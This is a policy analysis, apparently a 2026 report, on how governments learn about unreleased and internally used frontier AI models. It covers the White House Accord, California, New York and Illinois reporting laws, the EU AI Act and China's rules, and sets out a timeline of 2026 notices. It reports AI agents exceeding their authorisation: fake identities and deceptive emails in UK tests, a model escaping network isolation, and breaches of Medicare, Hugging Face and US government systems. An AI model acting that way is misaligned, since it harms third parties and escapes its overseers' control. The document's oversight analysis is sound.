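On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* reports, based on the accord's text, that each company will put in place four layers of control and audit, including strong internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they follow the goals set for them. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk.

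Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The executive order Trump signed the same day mostly changes vocabulary and places no duties on companies.

Companies that keep these promises will produce more information about their unreleased models, but much of it will go to private evaluators. OpenAI has signed agreements with four of them, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and internal documents, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones, for signs that they covertly work against their developers.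 METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

These evaluators may therefore see a model while it is still in training, a stage the August framework would treat as too early for submission. They are mainly checking whether OpenAI can control its models, not whether the models could break into a Chinese network. OpenAI and the evaluators plan to publish reports, which officials can read at the same time as the public. The Associated Press notes that the companies can also limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

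Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the Accord, and later put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. In that role, Clayton could ask companies for the evaluators' findings. But in November the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

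Another voluntary document gives agencies a more direct way to learn about unreleased models. On October 16 CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly non-public ones with reduced safeguards. Companies should tell CAISI and the NSA when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break through its controls, and should also share near-misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Officials might learn about an internal model from such a report, but a company would have no incident to report for an equally capable model that stayed within its controls.

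### UK AISI's access to American models

UK AISI has no more power than CAISI to demand a model, but it has more money, and developers have given it considerable access. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without important cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. The institute is building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Testers with access only to the public version, which has its safeguards on, might never have seen this behaviour.

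Politico reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Reuters, which relayed the report in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), received no immediate response from the White House or the two companies.

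If the American review takes the full 30 days before a release to trusted partners, British testers would get a model at about the same time as those partners. The British government would then learn about new American capabilities roughly a month after the American government, and possibly no earlier than a bank with trusted access. The institute also had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

The delay also has a drawback for Washington. In 2024 the two institutes planned to work together on feedback to developers, and the British one has about eight times CAISI's budget. If it finds something that CAISI missed, American officials would now learn of it later. RUSI warns that allies who can lose access to American models overnight will put more effort into building their own. Washington would then know even less about unreleased models in those countries' laboratories.

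Under Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself under published terms, so it relies less on developers' invitations. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. They have been more willing to open their models to CAISI and UK AISI, which cannot punish them for what the tests find.

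## Laws that require reports on internally used models

For about a year, until January 2025, American developers were legally required to tell the federal government about powerful models they were still training. Three states have since passed laws requiring developers to report to state offices on the risks of models they use internally. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's rules cover such models, and China exempts developers that offer nothing to the public.

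### The lapsed federal duty

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from private companies for national defense. Until Commerce chose a different threshold, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

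An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition. About 29,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that total, so the order mainly concerned models that did not exist yet.

Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from theft, who held the resulting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the model did in safety tests. They had to report all of this even if they meant to keep the model for their own staff.

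In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have notified the bureau of any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to start within six months, so the bureau would have learned of some models before they existed. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

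Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* counts the order among several abandoned attempts to oversee frontier developers, along with a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

The reports were limited because advance notice of a training run gives the run's size but not the model's capabilities, which even the developer doesn't know yet. The order also had no procedure for passing the reports from Commerce to the president. But the reports did reach a cabinet department, which no American reporting law now in force guarantees.

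### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirement for internal models applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Subdivision (d) of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that they carry out on their internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer".

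Unlike Biden's order, California's law has a revenue test, which exempts the kind of company that officials know least about. Safe Superintelligence has no product and so presumably little revenue. If so, it would not have to send California any summaries, however powerful its models were.

The summaries cover risk, and the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, the term means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

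- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- escaped the control of its developer or user;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

A model that helps human operators break into a foreign network is probably the kind a president would most want to know about, but it fits none of the three, so a developer could leave it out of an honest summary. For internal models, the California and New York laws require companies to report only assessments of specific dangers. Just Security overstates this requirement when it writes that the laws require companies to disclose their models' capabilities.

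The law also does not specify the form of a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what a developer must disclose about its internal deployments. A company could apparently comply without giving a model's name, the date staff began using it, or the number of copies running.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites, where officials in both Washington and Beijing could have read them. Amendments listed in a California State Assembly committee analysis removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries instead.

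Under the final version, the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information", and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Kwon and Casper write that the state may pass reports on to the federal government. But the clause they cite, section 22757.13(e)(1), covers only reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees. It doesn't forbid the office to share an internal-use summary with the federal government, but it doesn't authorize it either, and a cautious state lawyer would probably advise against it. The governor is better placed to see the summaries, because the office is part of his administration.

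Incident reports can reach other parts of government more easily. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which can be "any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". That could be the FBI, so in the worst cases a federal agency might learn of an incident before the state's emergency office does. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports will go to legislators and the governor, possibly with companies' trade secrets removed. Under the statute, however, officials "may transmit" the reports but don't have to, and the federal government is also a possible recipient.

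However, few incidents qualify. Three of the four kinds of incident in the statute require actual harm, usually death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when an OpenAI research model got past its network isolation in September 2026. OpenAI's duty to report the incident to California would depend on whether the model had used deception and on how the company judged the added risk.

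The emergency office, Cal OES, receives both summaries and incident reports through one online portal. From January 2027, it must also send the governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymized and combined so that a reader could learn that something had gone wrong at a laboratory but not which one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The act copies much of SB 53, including the size and revenue tests and the quarterly summaries. Developers send these summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California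 it only has to give notice.

The most important difference for the federal government is in section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which lets the office send incident reports or summaries of internal-use assessments "to other governmental entities at their discretion". The act does not define "governmental entities" or limit the phrase to New York, so a federal agency could ask the office for a summary and the office could lawfully provide it. The act names the state attorney general as a recipient the office should consider, but does not mention the president, the NSA or CAISI.

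New York also gives developers less time to report incidents. They must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, offices and main owners, and a contact person for inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities", but it does not list models.

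The act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company whose staff used an internal model only in San Francisco could argue that the act did not cover that model. The argument would be hard to sustain if an engineer logged in from a Manhattan office, but a company could keep a sensitive model off its New York computers to avoid this.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The size threshold is again 10^26 operations, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces to Biden's executive order. The internal-use summaries go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The clause on sharing with the federal government names only incident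 reports, so it leaves out these summaries, as California's does.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit, starting in 2028. Large developers must hire an independent auditor and give it access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law but doesn't assess how capable its models are. The company can redact the report before state officials see it, on grounds that include trade secrets and national security, so the auditor may know more about an internal model than the state does.

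Governments can also learn about internal models from employees. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against staff whose work covers critical safety risks if they disclose certain dangers to the state or to "a federal authority". Such an employee could tell the federal government about an internal model that they reasonably believed posed a specific and substantial danger to public safety. This protection does not cover an employee who reports only that a model is highly capable.

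### The EU AI Act

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the criterion for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The act presumes that a model meets the criterion if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers have to reserve computing power before a large training run, so they will often know early that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission could hear of the model before training has finished.

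This would be the earliest compulsory notice now in force if it applied to models that a company keeps for itself. Whether it does is "an open question", according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026).

The case for coverage starts with Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for the provider's own use. Because the notice concerns models rather than systems, Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, which says that a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can seldom do much with a bare model, so companies usually connect it to tools and data, which turns it into a system. On this reading, the act would cover most internal models in working use.

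Under the same recital, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Companies will rely on this exception. It would cover a model that sorts the payroll department's email. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that writes the code for next year's commercial model, because the company may have nothing to sell next year without it. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

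Pistillo examines two further objections. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper answer that the first exemption covers genuine scientific work, such as models that researchers build to study safety, but not the use of AI to speed up work on a commercial product. They read the second exemption as covering the period before any deployment, so they think it would stop applying once staff began to rely on the model.

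The act may not cover a model that an American company's staff use only in California, because "putting into service" for one's own use means use in the Union. Pistillo lists another possible basis for applying the act, the use of a system's output in the Union. If engineers in Paris or Dublin ship code that an internal model wrote in California, the Commission could try that argument, which no court has settled.

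Even if the act applies, the Commission may receive little detail about internal models. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, developers write a Model Report that gives test results and describes the model's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues quote the requirement that it explain how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models, which would be valuable to an analyst. But Kwon and Casper note that a Model Report is due only when the developer puts the model on the market. For an internal model, the Commission mainly gets reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which describes procedures in general terms.

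National leaders have no right to receive these documents. If the French company Mistral trained a model above the threshold, it would have to notify the European Commission, not the French president. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, so governments might learn of a model from that list.

### China's exemption and informal channels

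China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Officials therefore learn formally about many models around the time of launch, but the measures do not require Alibaba or DeepSeek to report a model it keeps in-house.

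The Chinese government has other ways to ask companies for information. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work, and many large private companies have Communist Party committees. Senior leaders also meet executives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model.

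Outsiders can only guess what passes through these channels. A Chinese official who asks about an unreleased model can probably get an answer sooner than an American official, because refusing would be riskier for a Chinese company. The answer may be less reliable, though, because executives who depend on official favor have a reason to exaggerate a model's strength, or to play it down if they fear that the state will take control of it. China's leader could plausibly be better informed than the American president or merely more confident, and the public evidence does not show which.

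### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws they studied. They published their paper in January 2026, before New York finalized the text of its law and before Illinois acted, and the later laws narrow some of those gaps.

The first gap Kwon and Casper identify is unclear scope. California and New York require developers to review a model's risks before deciding to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", nor does the Illinois law that copied the phrase. The word matters less for the quarterly summaries than Kwon and Casper suggest, because that duty covers "any assessment" of internal use, extensive or not. But the company largely decides when to make an assessment, which weakens the duty. Biden's order avoided unclear scope by counting computing operations, which a company can't redefine, although the count gives little information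 about how a model is used.

The second gap is that assessments happen at fixed points while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the model may be much more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. Illinois has the same three-month interval. If the best time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months, and a summary is already somewhat out of date when it arrives. The EU code ties new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools, but the provider judges whether a change is material.

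The third gap is that regulators can't independently find out which models a company has. New York's register and a similar one in Illinois identify companies but not their models. Illinois's audits come closest to checking companies' statements, but they will not begin until 2028. Kwon and Casper value whistleblower protection because employees may be the only people who could expose a false report. California and Illinois provide this protection, but New York's act does not.

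Fines are unlikely to make up for this. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to the state's committee analysis. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, even $10 million is trivial compared with the value of a few months' secrecy.

### What developers owe Sacramento or Brussels but not Washington

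An American developer such as Anthropic that assesses the catastrophic risk of a model used only by its staff must send California a summary of the assessment. From January 2027 it will probably have to send one to New York and Illinois too, and on the broader reading of the AI Act it may also have to notify the EU. It does not have to report anything to the federal government, because Executive Order 14409 made testing voluntary and nothing has replaced Biden's reporting requirement.

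Federal officials could ask the company, which might well agree. They could also ask New York, which will have the clearest authority to share. The European Commission would have more difficulty sharing, because the AI Act lets it exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement.

A summary from California's government could be useful if it revealed that a model existed, even though it would not show the president how much stronger the country had become. A federal official could then ask the laboratory for the rest. The model's name and a date would be enough to prompt that request, but none of the state laws clearly requires them.

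Sharing the summaries more widely gives foreign intelligence services more places to look for them, and those services could conceivably read a summary that the president has never seen. By 2027, offices in three states will hold confidential accounts of the risks of internally used models, and an emergency agency is unlikely to guard its files as well as the NSA does.

Federal officials may also lose the state reports before using them. National Law Review notes that Hochul first signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. If the federal government overrode the state laws without imposing its own reporting duty, no American government would have a legal right to regular reports on internal models. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, so a federal rule could send those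 reports to Washington first. The incident practices that CAISI and the NSA published in October 2026 might qualify, since California's statute allows for guidance documents, but California would decide.

| Law | Trigger | Content on internal models | Deadline | Recipient | Would a national leader see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training, or planning to train, above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security, holders of weights, safety tests | Ongoing; quarterly under the 2024 proposal | US Commerce Department | Possibly, through the Commerce Secretary; no set procedure |
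| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for summaries | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; incidents | Summaries every three months or on the developer's schedule; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | State Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | Unlikely for summaries; possible for incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, with a link to New York | As in California | Summaries every three months or as agreed; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | Possible, if the office shares them |
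| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus compliance audits from 2028 | Summaries every three months or as agreed; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | State emergency agency; also the attorney general for incidents | Unlikely for summaries; possible for incidents |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk criterion, presumed above 10^25 operations; coverage of internal-only models disputed | Notice that the model meets the criterion; safety framework and serious incidents under the code | Notice within two weeks | European Commission | Not by right; perhaps through the published list |
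| China's 2023 measures | Generative AI service to the public in mainland China | None for developers without a public service | None | None | Only through informal channels (conjecture) |

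## How late governments learned of new capabilities and incidents in 2026

In 2026, American officials learned of new models mostly through company briefings and phone calls. Governments learned of incidents from the companies, from victims and, in Australia's case, from an email to a public mailbox. News reports and company documents give enough dates for these contacts to measure some of the delays, but they usually date the public announcement more precisely than the first notice to a government.

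### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour internal review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the card on April 7, so the public got the test results six weeks after staff got the model, somewhat longer than the month in Buck's account.

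An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on what Mythos Preview could do in both attack and defense before "any external release", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. In late March, Anthropic confirmed that early customers were already testing the model. If "external release" includes that testing, officials knew within about a month of February 24, but if it means only the April launch, they may have waited up to six weeks.

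Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also confirmed the briefing, saying that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Both accounts come from the company, but officials' actions support them. About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI security by phone with the heads of seven technology companies, including Anthropic. Around the time of the launch, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about the model. The government also asked banks that had access to the model to use it to search for vulnerabilities.

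This is probably the best example of an early briefing that worked. Officials warned the banks before hackers could get a comparable tool. As Just Security points out, officials had time to do this because of Anthropic's goodwill.

The briefing was less useful to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA had only been told about it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had received full access about a week earlier, roughly two months after the launch. The White House still had not given CISA clear instructions on how to use the model.

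The Pentagon may have known too little about Anthropic's Mythos Preview when it acted against the company in March. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview by then. A forum commenter, joanv, has asked how much the Pentagon knew about the model during the dispute, and neither side has answered publicly. The Pentagon may not have known about the model at all, though the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, would be using it a few weeks later.

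State officials do not seem to have been better informed. *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from Cal OES, the California office that receives confidential summaries under SB 53, relied on press reports and Anthropic's statements. But the office could hardly have quoted a confidential summary in a bulletin meant for wide circulation, so it may have known more than it wrote.

### The June export controls

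Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that he was answering an administration request for feedback. By the next morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were discussing what to do.

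At 1 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic got a call giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Jassy's warning reached the top of the White House in less than a day, but it came from another company and concerned a product already on sale. Before that, Anthropic had assured officials that the model was safe. Officials may have understood its capabilities well enough but misjudged how easily a stranger could use them, and a briefing from the developer alone does little to prevent that kind of mistake.

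Anthropic complained that the government gave it only "verbal evidence" of the problem. It said that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. When the controls ended, the company said they had followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relays a claim about another possible reason for the controls, from one unnamed person who told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos 5.

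On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The America First Policy Institute says the controls on Fable 5 ended on June 30.

The evidence that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos while the controls were in force is weak. Yellow's *Anthropic's Mythos Successor Is Ready, But Washington Still Holds The Switch* dates the end of training to about June 21, nine days after the controls began. It relies on a single AI watcher, Andrew Curran, who could not confirm the model's name or whether Anthropic would release it. The model may have been Model 2, but that is a guess. If Curran was right, foreign employees whom the government had barred from Mythos 5 could have spent several days working with a better model. Lutnick's letter would not have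 prevented this, whether or not he knew about the new model.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the federal government before releasing it. The company said it would start with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had given the government their names, Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. On June 25, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Gold's source said both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

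In this case, a company and its government had reached the same view of a model before the public could use it, which is roughly what a leader would need before speaking about it. The date of the preview isn't public, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI's staff had been working with GPT-5.6 by then.

The outcome was also less disruptive than with Fable. OpenAI agreed to a slower release, and no customers suddenly lost access to a product. The timing probably helped, since the government had shut down its competitor's models less than two weeks earlier, giving OpenAI strong reason to cooperate.

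The arrangement was still improvised. Trump's June order had provided for a voluntary review, but officials had not yet worked out how to run it. Gold found companies confused about who was in charge, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from Commerce. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the White House was approving the partner lists for both companies' restricted models. Approving the lists gave officials a say over which outsiders could use a model, but did not by itself give them information about what the companies' own staff were using.

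### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented delay of the year was in Australia, where a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the sequence of events.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by August 12. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. That was 83 days after the breach. (It was still June 18 in California when the breach happened, so a count from that date to September 10 gives 84.)

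Nobody at the agency saw the email until the following afternoon. Staff began checking the claim on Monday, September 14. The next day they confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, heard on September 17. The offices of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his deputy heard on September 19, and so did Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator.

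The news was probably slow to reach more senior people because officials had rated the incident "low" in impact. By the usual standards they were right, since they had no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But it was also the first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system. An event like that will get a low rating on a scale that measures damage, even if what it reveals about the model matters more than the damage.

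Gallagher said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22. Albanese announced the breach two days later, after speaking to Altman, and said the company had taken "way too long", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). KBIA reports that he dated the breach to July 18, but the documents date it a month earlier.

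Ministerial staff had worried that OpenAI would publish first. They had read that the company planned to report incidents publicly within six business days of their being ready for disclosure, or within 12 if an incident needed a minor investigation. If the longer period had started on August 12, it would have ended on August 28, nearly two weeks before the email.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later conceded that the company should have been "a lot faster", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. He promised that it would in future alert Singapore's authorities as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but he set no deadline, and a company can take a long time to become confident. He did fairly point out that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the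 company does.

American agencies had a similar experience in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). The sites included those of the Census Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026).

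### Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, says its systems were hacked between July 9 and 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on July 16 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible.

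OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, still unaware that its own agents were behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison, lists what happened next. On July 19 OpenAI began investigating an intrusion into its own systems. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, which made it realise that the two incidents were the same. It told the public on July 21.

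Law enforcement therefore knew about the attack for at least four days before anyone could tell investigators that an American laboratory was responsible. During that time, they could reasonably have suspected a foreign government.

In its July 21 notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That seems accurate for the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on itself. OpenAI had also seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the date it "knew" depends on how much a company must understand to count as knowing.

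The notice revealed a new model as well as an incident. OpenAI said that one of the models involved was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, it described that model as an internal research prototype that was "never intended for public release". Without the attack, the public might never have heard of it. OpenAI did not say that it had told the government about the model beforehand.

On July 30 Anthropic said that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta also admitted that a model had hacked real systems during testing. In September Google confirmed an incident from a test in May. OpenAI had paused one internal model before it told the public about it in July.

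### The dates side by side

For a new model, the second column gives the date staff began using it or the date it finished training.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | A government was told | Public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | By February 24 | Before the April 7 launch, possibly by late March | Late March (leak); April 7 (test results) |
| Weakness in Fable 5's safeguards | Model on sale from June 9 | June 12 | June 11, by Amazon | June 12 |
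| Reported successor to Mythos 5 | By about June 21 (unconfirmed) | | | About June 21 (unconfirmed) |
| GPT-5.6 | | | Before its limited release in late June | June 25 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By about mid-July | | | August 14 |
| OpenAI's paused internal model | | Before the July disclosure | | July |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| US government websites | | | | Late September |
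| Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 20 | By July 16, by Hugging Face, attacker unknown | July 16 (attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | | | July 30 |
| Google's test | May | | | September |

### When companies tell governments

Every known notice to a government came when a company was about to give a model to outsiders or after something had gone wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI briefed officials before releasing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. Amazon, OpenAI and Hugging Face reported a weakness or a breach.

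The companies' incentives explain this fairly well. A developer about to release a powerful model wants the government's support, and since June it has also had to worry about being shut down. After a breach, it can expect the victim to find out. Neither pressure applies to a model that works as intended and stays inside the company.

But the pattern may partly reflect which briefings become public. Outsiders mostly hear about models that a company releases or that cause trouble, so they would also mostly hear about briefings on those models. If Anthropic had privately told the NSA about Model 2 in July, the table would look the same. Some of CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models could have been cases like this.

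Model 2 is also a partial exception. Anthropic described it in a regular risk report, although it had no plan to release the model and reported no accident that compelled it to disclose it. Routine reporting can therefore reveal an internal model. But the report was public, so unless Anthropic had briefed officials separately, the US government learned about the model at the same time as the Chinese government.

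### What a developer has not noticed

A developer's late discovery of an incident can account for much of the delay in reporting it, as in the Medicare case. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach*. The company was therefore unaware of the breach for 43 to 54 of the 83 days and knew about it for the other 29 to 40. The news then took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

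If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had applied here, counted from August 12, Australia would have learned of the breach on August 15, still 57 days after it happened, and only better monitoring could have made that much sooner.

A company's ignorance of an incident does not fully excuse late notice, because the company decides how hard to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of old training and testing runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack, and an earlier review might have found it sooner. Victims can also detect breaches themselves, as Hugging Face did. Australia's agencies missed the breach of their own portal, and a government inquiry is examining why.

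The excuse is much weaker for capabilities. Anthropic wrote that "early indications" during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and this worried the company enough to arrange the special review before staff could use the model. It could have told the US government in February, so the weeks before that briefing were largely a matter of choice, unlike most of the Medicare delay.

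How a warning is sent also affects how quickly officials see it. Jassy's warning reached the top of the White House within a day, while nobody opened OpenAI's email to a shared inbox for about a day and a half.

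## Clearances, secrecy and the path from laboratory to national leader

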